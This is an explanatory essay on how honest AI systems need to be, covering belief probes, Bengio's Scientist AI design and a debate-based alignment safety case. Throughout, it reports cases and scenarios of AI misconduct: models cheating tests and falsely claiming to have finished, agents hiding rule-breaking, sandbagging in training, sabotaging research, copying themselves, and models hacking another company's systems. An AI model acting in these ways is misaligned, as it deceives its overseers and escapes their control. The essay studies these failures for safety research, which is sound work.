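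Whether a model uses a belief is the hardest thing to judge. A model has to work out the real total to follow Bob's rule for sums, which accepts only totals whose first digit is one too high, but it needs only the city's longitude to follow his rule for hemispheres. Even so, the best probes recovered about 92% of the difference on the hemisphere questions, so the model seems to have worked out which hemisphere the city was in and then perhaps ignored it. If a belief has to guide what the model does, it is not clear that the model was lying when it put New York in the south.

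Whether the model uses the representation being read hardly matters to an engineer looking for bugs. She is asking about the code, not the model's sincerity, so an accurate reading would tell her about the fault even if the model never used it. But it matters a great deal for questions about plans. If someone asks an AI whether it intends to copy itself to another company's computers, a representation that doesn't affect its actions is no help, however well it meets the other standards.

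A representation could also guide the model's behavior and be wrong. An honest report of it would then be false, and developers who chose among probes by checking them against the facts would reject the one that had found the model's belief. Li and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-4.1, which was less likely to reveal its secrets after training on correct labels than after training on labels that matched its mistaken beliefs.

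Incoherence causes a different problem. If the reviewer's activations give a probability of 0.7 that the code is correct and 0.6 that it is faulty, Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty no longer clearly applies, because it asks for the most probable answer according to a single consistent set of beliefs. The firm could still treat the reading as a warning and have someone check the code, but it could not use the reading to show that the reviewer had lied.

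Worst-case honesty needs a representation that meets all four standards on every question someone might ask, and a reporter that is sure to find it. For average-case honesty, it could be enough for the standards to hold fairly well on the questions people usually ask. Herrmann and Levinstein regard measuring beliefs as one of several tools, and not always a necessary one. They note that some researchers hope to avoid measuring beliefs by building systems that don't deceive.

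## Predictors designed to have no stake in their answers

Confession training and probes both start from a model that may be hiding something. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who founded the non-profit LawZero to pursue the idea, wants instead to build a model that has no reason to hide anything. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe this design, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. In a talk the same year, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compares the design to the laws of physics, which have no preference about what happens. The 2026 paper on the "disinterested" predictor gives a semi-formal argument for the proposal.

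### Marking who said what

A language model trained on false sentences learns to write them. In Bengio's proposal, developers would first rewrite the training data so that every entry is true. If a Flat Earth website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, they would record that the website claimed this in 2025. They would record only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as plain facts. Everything else, including the claims in scientific papers, would be attributed to its source.

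People can then ask the predictor about a person ("Would an engineer say that this code is correct?") or about the code itself ("Is this code correct?"). But most of the data would consist of things people said, so the predictor would get little direct practice with the second kind of question.

Bengio and colleagues therefore add a component called the Explainer, which suggests unobserved statements that might account for an entry. If the entry records that somebody claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its suggestions. The predictor must then estimate the probability that X is true, even though nobody has labelled the claim true or false.

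### One fact and several witnesses

Suppose three engineers each write that a shop's payment code has a bug. One theory treats their remarks as unrelated, with a 50% chance that any engineer would write this. The chance that all three do is 0.5³, or 12.5%. A second theory adds an unobserved fact, the bug, which has a 50% chance of existing. Engineers report it 90% of the time if it exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of three reports is then

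0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

The second theory makes the remarks about three times as likely, and with ten engineers it would make them about 180 times as likely. It is longer, though, and the design halves a theory's starting probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. But a general rule that engineers tend to report real bugs has to be written down only once, and it helps explain remarks about thousands of programs.

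But there is a stronger version of the imitation theory, in which perhaps the engineers all heard the same rumour. Replacing "the bug exists" with "engineers believe that the bug exists" doesn't change the arithmetic. The bug's existence is a better explanation only because it explains other things too. Suppose there is also a payment log, which shows a double charge 90% of the time if the bug exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the bug explains both the remarks and the log, the chance of seeing them all is about 32.8%. If a rumour explains the remarks and an unrelated bug explains the log, the chance is 18.3%. The first theory makes the evidence 1.8 times as likely, and if the same pattern held for ten separate bugs, it would make the evidence about 350 times as likely.

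Bengio and colleagues expect theories that include such facts to win once there is enough data. They list this as an assumption to test. The example partly supports them, because a good predictor will probably represent the bug somewhere. But it doesn't show that the predictor will connect the words "this code has a bug" to the bug rather than to the engineers' opinion of the code.

### What training aims at

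Several theories usually fit the same data. The design weights each one by its starting probability and by how well it predicts the data, then averages their answers. If two theories with equal weight put the chance that an action causes harm at 80% and 0%, the answer is 40%. The training objective is zero only for a predictor that matches this weighted average, called the Bayesian posterior, on every question.

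Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because it has no separate policy about what to report. Having no such policy is a different standard from saying what one believes. They accept that a network might work something out in its hidden layers and never reveal it. They note that this would not violate their standard of caution, which concerns only overconfident answers.

The rule against rewarding a predictor for the effects of its predictions also forbids developers from choosing between versions of it by their accuracy after release. A published price forecast can move the price, so developers who kept the most accurate version might select one whose forecasts helped cause the prices they predicted. Each training run also uses a fixed set of data. The predictor can still estimate what would happen if someone published its forecast. Ordinary code around it, which people can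 inspect, then decides whether to release the forecast.

### Two claims and their assumptions

The first claim, about accuracy, is that as computation increases, the predictor should almost never be confident where the posterior is not. For example, it should almost never assign a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior assigns it less than 90%. The proof is short because it assumes that the predictor's answers converge on the posterior for the questions people will ask.

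In his talk, Bengio concludes from this that people can trust the predictor when it is confident, although it may answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out. Nobody can say now whether an action will definitely cause harm, so he would ask whether the probability of harm lies in some range, such as 0.90 to 0.95. That question has a definite answer once the data and the starting probabilities are fixed.

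The second claim is about safety. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into bands according to how far they are from the training target. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's numbers are still random. Let C be a limit on how many times larger training can make that share. Then

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

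If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, even after a guardrail has blocked some of them, would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. That risk is calculated from the posterior, so a hazard that the posterior misses doesn't count.

The inequality follows from a few lines of algebra, but the result depends on C and R being small. The argument for a small C is that nothing in the training signal favors dangerous predictors. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and to cause severe harm it would have to approve 100 bad messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or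 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem doesn't need the errors to be independent, but that tiny number does. A single misunderstanding can cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of the predictors in a band took "harmful" to mean "harmful in a way that a reviewer would notice", and the bad messages were subtle enough, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues reply that a systematic misreading would tend to clash with paraphrases and logical consequences that training also covers, so it should be rare. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate R or C directly. A search could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

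### Solved, avoided or assumed

Bengio says in the talk that the design does not solve ELK, and the 2026 paper calls the problem only partly mitigated. The design is strongest against an AI that lies to serve a goal, because the training is meant to give the AI no goals. But a human simulator can give false answers without any motive.

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. But their theorem about correct feedback covers only training methods that favor neither the honest system nor the simulator, and Bengio's objective is supposed to distinguish the two. In Friedl and colleagues' weather example, the starting probabilities and the weather reports determine the posterior probability of sunshine. A simulator that gave a different number would be further from the training target, even if nobody could see the sky. If developers could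 implement this objective, the theorem would not apply.

The difficulty moves to the starting probabilities, which have to connect the words "the sun was shining" to sunshine. Developers might instead end up with starting probabilities that connect the words to what a well-informed observer would conclude. These would also have a unique posterior, which a predictor could match perfectly. Bengio and colleagues assume in their mathematics that every statement has a variable that equals 1 when the statement is true. They separately assume that a trained network will read statements this way, and they support this with informal arguments. The design therefore avoids the part of ELK about motives, but it relies on an assumption to handle much of the part about meaning.

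Their main argument is that a statement's meaning has to fit everything else in the data, including translations, contradictions and measurements. A strange meaning makes a theory longer, so the theory must predict better to make up for it. This seems a good argument against arbitrary meanings. It is weaker against reading a statement as "what careful people would conclude", because those conclusions are also consistent across translations and mostly obey logic. That reading goes wrong only where people are fooled, as when they approve code that later fails. Records of such failures would count against it but, as with the vault's trusted operator, not against a simulator of better-informed people.

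Bengio named this one when asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. He has arguments that the meanings of unobserved statements shouldn't drift, but he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the predictor uses a statement the same way as an ordinary language model. This could catch bizarre meanings, but the test would be poor at detecting drift towards what people would say, because an ordinary model learned its usage from people.

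Marking the data helps in one respect. In the diamond vault, a carefully marked entry records that the camera showed a diamond, not that the diamond was in the room. Tampering is then one possible explanation of the picture, just as a false belief is one possible explanation of a remark. The theories are also written in ordinary language, mathematics or code, which should reduce ontology mismatch, though a theory in code need not contain any human concept. The inference machine is still a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues concede that it could hold beliefs it never states, so ELK is not fully resolved.

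### When computation runs out

Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, because that would mean adding up an enormous number of possible explanations. A network has to approximate it, and Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it could fall short.

The first problem is that training may miss a good theory. They compare training to looking for every mountain in the world with an altimeter and very poor eyesight. The searcher might guess from the terrain where other mountains are, but she can't be sure of finding them all without standing on every spot. If the missing theory is the one that predicts harm, the average will be too reassuring, and nothing will indicate that a theory is missing. They propose giving the system every theory that human scientists have suggested, which would prevent some oversights but can't supply a theory that nobody has thought of.

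The second is getting the details of a theory slightly wrong. They suggest estimating the size of this error and making the guardrail stricter when the estimate is uncertain. This problem seems more manageable, because more computation should shrink the error. They see this as a major advantage over current training, in which extra computation may make deception more likely.

Limited computation also affects which theories the system relies on. Quantum physics is more accurate than chemistry, but using it to work out the behaviour of a large molecule takes too much computation, so the system would rely on chemistry. Similarly, when working out what a program does takes a lot of computation, the system might rely on a simpler theory of what people would say about the program. The accuracy claims hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and the 2026 paper leaves the size of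 the error under limited data and computation to future work.

### Cost and usefulness

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that training a system to be honest requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good predictor would keep all the abilities of an ordinary language model. For example, it could predict the next word by estimating the probability that the statement "the text continues with this word" is true. They expect the same architecture, data and computation to be enough, but they haven't tested this.

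The design might need less real-world data. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page, and AlphaGo became superhuman by practising on games it generated from them. Bengio and colleagues hope a world model could generate practice questions in the same way. But the model would first have to learn the rules of the world, and Bengio and colleagues say model-based methods have generally done less well where the rules aren't given. Developers would also have to mark the source of every document and pay for the Explainer. Whether the whole system would meet ARC's condition on cost is an open question.

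A pure predictor is also less useful than an AI that can do a job. Developers could put it inside a larger system that acts, but training the predictor on the results of those actions would break the rule about consequences. They could also use it as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so whoever builds it would have to keep up with the developers of the most capable agents. The 2026 analysis also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which isn't true in an emergency.

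The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the plan doesn't work out what would happen if it succeeded, and that Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agents. Bengio and his co-authors concede part of this in their 2025 proposal. They say a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and carrying out the answers. They would have another copy of the system screen such requests, and they add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

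The 2026 paper reports no experiments. The 2025 proposal cites small systems that learned to sample causal theories roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, but only in narrow subjects with short theories. Researchers could run some informative tests now, such as checking whether a model gives different answers to "X is true" and "people say X" on questions that people are known to get wrong.

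In the short term, the 2025 plan is to build a guardrail by further training an existing language model. The 2026 safety argument requires a predictor that did not start out as a language model, because a language model may already have picked up human drives and a habit of imitating people. Experiments on a converted language model could still provide evidence about the approach, but the safety argument would not apply to the guardrail that developers could build soonest.

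## How much honesty early transformative systems need

The methods described so far don't guarantee honesty in the worst case. This matters less if the first AIs that transform research or the economy can be useful and safe without such a guarantee. How honest these early systems have to be depends on what people use them for and how much people lose if an AI misleads them once.

### Getting by without a guarantee

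If ELK is easy in practice, as some optimists expect, average-case honesty may always be enough. Others expect ELK to be hard only for superintelligent AI, in which case average-case honesty only has to be enough until AIs supervised by simpler methods, such as debate, have helped people reach a safer and more stable position, perhaps by solving alignment.

Christiano and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a method relying on AI being unable to outsmart people would last long enough. Such a method could fail very quickly once AI becomes superhuman in some important area. Researchers might find this failure hard to study in advance, and they might get no clear warning until the danger was close. Fast progress would leave them even less time. Even if no worst-case solution exists, Christiano and colleagues think looking for one is useful. Listing the ways a method can fail shows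 people what to measure and prepares them to hand the problem over to AIs that may have uneven abilities and need close supervision.

Methods like confession training look more attractive if AIs can finish the work of alignment. The methods then only have to work on a roughly human-level AI that can do alignment research, not on a superintelligence. Sceptics doubt that such an AI would get far, because they think human researchers have made little progress on the hardest parts of alignment. They take it as a bad sign that many of these researchers have turned to recruiting others, building AIs to do the research, or trying to slow AI development. They also see no reason to expect companies that put far more effort into capabilities than into safety to change priorities in the middle of a race.

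The comparison with people leaves out numbers and cost. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI that is as good as one researcher. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), each automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. When a problem rewards many attempts, many cheap researchers can succeed even if a lot of their ideas are mediocre.

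But many attempts help only if somebody can recognise a good one, which is difficult with ELK. In the game between a builder and a breaker, people can often check a counterexample once someone has stated it, so AIs might be very useful for attacking proposed solutions. Confirming that a strategy has no counterexample is much harder. The sceptics' point about priorities also has some support. In one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share was about 12% for research driven by AI. One week doesn't show a trend, but putting safety first would take a very large change.

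### How much research AI already leads

The same Mint article describes an index that Anthropic published in September 2026 to measure how much of its research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where an AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

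Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the measured work had reached AL5. Anthropic based the index on its own records, including Slack messages, so outsiders would struggle to reproduce it. The index also doesn't measure how honestly Claude reports on its work. Even so, a rise of that size in six months supports the worry that methods for human-level AI may be useful only for a short time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports similarly fast progress in one research skill, rerunning a published paper's code and data to confirm its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly exhausted the benchmark fifteen months later.

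Someone who gives an AI a high-level prompt and looks at the finished work depends far more on the AI's own account than someone who directs each step and can see much of what it does. People also have less time for each piece of work as the AI produces more. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, more than 30,000 agents (AIs that carry out tasks with some independence) were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August.

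Those agents made more than a billion decisions that month. If one in a million had involved a lie, there would have been about a thousand lies. They would be a nuisance if they were all about whether a test had passed, but even one could be a disaster if it was about whether a new model was safe to release.

### Work whose results people can check

A computer can run a program's tests and check every step of a formal proof. Behavioural honesty is enough for work like this. People could even manage without any honesty, because the checks don't depend on what the AI tells them. If the AI lies, they lose only the time it takes to redo the work, since they would have run the checks anyway.

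Honesty still saves a lot of effort. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, cite the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The rates for routine work are probably lower, since Bowkis and colleagues say such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. But an engineer who can trust an AI to say "I couldn't do this" gets much more out of it than one who has to verify every claim of success.

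Chen and colleagues' experiment shows what AIs can do when a score measures their success. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in smaller models, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards. For each fault, the agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept another benchmark hidden from them. In all ten cases, the model trained with the agents' top method also scored higher than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

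Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' score was also the highest of roughly 150, so some of their lead was luck. But people could learn all of this without trusting the agents.

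The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others hid that they had broken a rule. The researchers excluded these runs, so the cheating mostly wasted computing time. They may have missed some, but a trick that raised only the visible scores would not have helped on the hidden benchmark.

However, a check covers only what it tests. The online shop's code could pass every test and still charge two customers for the last item. A firm that treats the tests as proof that the code is correct is relying on the AI for something the firm hasn't checked, and a lie about the bug would lead to refunds, repairs and lost customers. Benchmarks for honesty have the same limit. Chen and colleagues' best method against deception also lowered deception on a model about 4.5 times larger and in simulated conversations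 of several turns. That is good evidence about behavioural honesty, but weaker evidence about what a model would say when no examiner knew the answer.

### Research whose quality is hard to judge

Some research tasks lack clear criteria for success. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, call such tasks "fuzzy". People can judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because people's judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory persuaded them to abandon the idea.

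Science usually recovers from such mistakes because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on this, because people might discover the mistake only by releasing a dangerous AI. Researchers also have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and probes, and judge what the results imply, because they can't give an AI the power to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does.

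Bowkis and colleagues imagine developers using each generation of AI to help work out whether the next one is safe. Suppose each assessment has a 95% chance of being right. After ten generations, the chance that all of them were right is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, but in practice a dangerous AI that was wrongly judged safe might then be used to assess its successor.

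The assessments could be wrong even if no AI tried to sabotage them. Developers train AIs on human approval, which leaves behind the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. The AIs may also make mistakes that no person would make, or use arguments that nobody can follow.

Honesty would help with only some of these mistakes. Suppose an AI doing research reports that a new model is safe, but knows that the experiment depended on a doubtful assumption. If it mentions the assumption, its reviewers learn something they would have missed. A human simulator wouldn't mention it, because its reviewers think the experiment is sound. People therefore need average-case honesty that extends to questions they can't check. But if the AI hasn't noticed the problem either, it will sincerely report the wrong conclusion, and more honesty won't help. People would need it to be a better researcher, or they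 would need other evidence.

The harm one lie does depends on how many conclusions rely on it. One false result among hundreds may do little harm. But suppose three experiments support the claim that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the experiments are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.1%. If they all use the same probe, and the 10% is the chance that this probe tracks what people would believe instead of the truth, the chance that all three mislead is 10%. Treating the experiments as independent would then underestimate the risk by a factor of 100. Bowkis and colleagues worry that this kind of error could make a safety assessment badly overconfident even if every individual result were correct. An AI can be truthful about each experiment and still leave people unaware that the experiments share a weakness.

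People already find such assessments difficult, and even a sincere author can rely on weak evidence or overlook a possibility. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. One objection was that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way the questions were framed. Another was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

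### A safety case that allows for errors

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) try to write one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. Their sketch is a good test of how much honesty such a case needs, because they assume the AI will sometimes give wrong answers and ask how many would be too many.

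In their example, one copy of the AI answers researchers' questions and can't run any code. Another works for perhaps twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection, on a job that might take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They ask the AI only about facts and methods in AI research, not about values. The main danger is that the AI will sabotage the research, for example by faking data.

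Developers would train the AI through debate, using a protocol like the one in which an estimator assigns probabilities to a prover's claims. The safety case then makes four claims:

1. The AI has learned to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An AI that plays that well gives wrong answers at most a small share of the time.
3. Continued training while the AI is in use keeps that share small.
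4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, which is closer to truthfulness. The claims therefore limit every kind of mistake, including lies, and the developers don't have to find out why an answer was wrong. This simplification is useful for research, where a confident mistake can do as much damage as a lie.

The fourth claim depends on the stakes being low, which means that a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let r be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between rounds of training, T the total number of decisions, and ε the share of answers that are still wrong after debate training. Compared with a perfectly aligned AI, the total loss then grows at most in proportion to

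r × k × √T + r × ε × T.

The first part shrinks per decision as T grows, because continued training corrects the mistakes it can detect, but the second part doesn't. If a bad decision costs at most $100 and 1% of the answers are wrong, the second part adds about $1 per decision indefinitely, which a company could easily accept. If a single decision could destroy the company, r would be enormous and the formula would not be reassuring.

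Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining mistake as if the AI had chosen it to do as much damage as possible, and then ask how many it would need for effective sabotage. Suppose that number is 30, and the AI takes 1,000 actions in each twelve-hour run, 1% of them bad. An average run contains ten bad actions. If these occur independently, the chance of 30 or more in one run is less than one in a million.

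But the average would also be 1% if the AI behaved perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and badly throughout the other one, sabotaging it. The safety case therefore needs evidence about whether bad actions cluster, as well as a low average. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre between runs, partly to stop the AI from spreading sabotage across several runs, which is a related danger.

Other parts of the case are also incomplete. Nobody can yet show that an AI didn't hold back in training, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap. The case also needs people to judge the smallest claims in a debate without systematic mistakes, and they expect this to be one of the hardest requirements to meet. Part of the ELK problem also comes up in the first claim, because training might take too long if the AI's knowledge, as in the AlphaFold example, is very hard to turn into arguments.

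Buhl and colleagues say that their argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a system after building it, while safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Buhl and colleagues partly avoid this criticism, because their argument covers training and continued use and shows which research is missing.

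If the gaps could be filled, average-case honesty would be enough for a great deal of research, as long as the mistakes didn't cluster and no small group of them could do serious harm. Early systems could then do alignment research, and their results might help with later systems that people couldn't use as safely.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

Suppose a company asks an AI whether a much more powerful successor is safe to release. If the answer is wrong, there may be no chance to retrain anything. Buhl and colleagues accept that their safety case fails here. The stakes are no longer low, so the fourth claim is false by definition. The third fails too, because the company can't rely on correcting the AI after a mistake.

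Suppose 10% of proposed successors are dangerous, and the AI adviser recognises 99% of these. Each proposed successor then has a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous and getting through. Over 20 such decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2%. Few people would accept that risk if the disaster were irreversible, although a 99% success rate would look excellent in research where people could correct mistakes.

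Uncertainty about what training produced raises this risk. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the adviser is a human simulator, which reports none of the dangers that its supervisors would miss. Suppose too that they would miss every danger in the successor. The chance of approving a dangerous successor then rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%, and about five sixths of that comes from the possibility that the adviser is a human simulator. Making an honest adviser more accurate would barely reduce the risk. The company would have to find out which kind it had, or get advice that didn't depend on the same training.

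Worst-case honesty would remove the risk that the adviser knows about the danger and doesn't report it. But the decision doesn't strictly require a guarantee that covers every way training could have gone, because the company needs only one AI to answer one question honestly. It could examine that AI's internals, ask AIs from other developers, or look for evidence that didn't come from an AI. None of this would be proof, but together it might be enough for a decision that people had to make anyway. Otherwise, it is safer to wait, or to release the successor in a way they can reverse.

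The adviser's honesty also matters less if its answer can only stop a release. A warning is worth investigating even if the AI may be lying, and a false warning usually causes delay. Reassurance needs a much higher standard, because a lie does the most harm when the company relies on it to release the successor. If the company would have released the successor anyway, a false reassurance leaves it no worse off than if it had never asked. In an emergency, though, delay can be as bad as a wrong decision, so a dishonest AI could do harm by raising a false alarm.

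Buhl and colleagues have two hopes for extending their approach to irreversible decisions, though they are far from confident that either will work. Developers could debate many possible actions before taking one, so that the error limit applies to proposals instead of finished actions. Evidence that an AI rarely makes mistakes might also make it likely that the AI is aligned more generally, in which case its remaining mistakes might be unimportant. They suggest that people may be less likely to misjudge a severe error than a trivial one. This could hold for accidental mistakes, but an AI that lied on purpose would save its lies for the occasions that mattered.

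### Whether honest answers would be enough

Even an AI that never lied would be of little use to someone who asked the wrong question. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, advising people who blame miasma, or bad air. The researchers think that if ten people fall ill after a party, the AI should say miasma was present, because in these people's picture of the world "miasma" stands for whatever makes illness spread through a group. If a poisoner had attacked the guests, the AI should say it wasn't miasma. These answers are honest and would help people tell an outbreak from a murder. But the people would still not know to wash their hands unless they asked what to do about the illness.

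An AI could volunteer whatever its listeners would want to know, which would help with the billion decisions a month that nobody has time to ask about. But it would have to judge which facts matter to people, and the honesty target was supposed to spare developers from teaching an AI what people care about. Requiring this judgment might not bring back the whole problem, because an AI can predict what people would want to hear about without sharing their concerns. Still, the AI could mislead people badly by choosing among true statements. Buhl and colleagues note that their debates might fail to catch a research paper that contains no false claims but still gives the wrong impression.

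Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to get guidance from an AI's plain answers without having it judge what is good. People would use the answers to decide which of several possible futures they liked best over the next 24 hours. They would pick the future in which they trusted the people who would make the next decision, usually themselves a day later, so they wouldn't have to judge the distant future. For example, a person might prefer a future in which the AI locked the door and he ate properly to one in which he missed a meal. His later self would choose the same way, and so on, until somebody was wise enough to judge the long-term consequences. The AI would take the action that this last person would prefer.

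This proposal uses only answers that people can already understand. It assumes that the AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it pursues complicated plans, that people are willing to leave the hard questions until later, and that they are basically reasonable. Small mistakes could also build up along the chain of choices, though Christiano and colleagues point out that people already run the same risk when they make decisions that shape who they will become. They don't claim the proposal removes all the danger. An AI trained to follow these choices might behave well in training and still cause a catastrophe once deployed.

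What an AI says can differ from what it does, which is a particular problem for agents. The research AI in Buhl and colleagues' safety case could write an accurate paper and still hide malicious code in the files it sent out, or copy itself to another computer. The safety case needs separate arguments to address these dangers. Buhl and colleagues list the step from honesty to alignment as an open problem, and ask how far honest answers would lead to good actions in an AI that isn't pretending to be aligned.

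People also have to be able to act on what an honest AI tells them. A few seconds' warning that an AI was about to disable a power station might come too late, and a warning about an AI's successor would achieve nothing if the company released the successor anyway. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for regulation and a wider slowdown. President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, while OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that AI companies would set a safe pace themselves. An honest warning about a new model would reach people who disagree this much about what to do, and a company that expected its rivals to go ahead might take the risk too.
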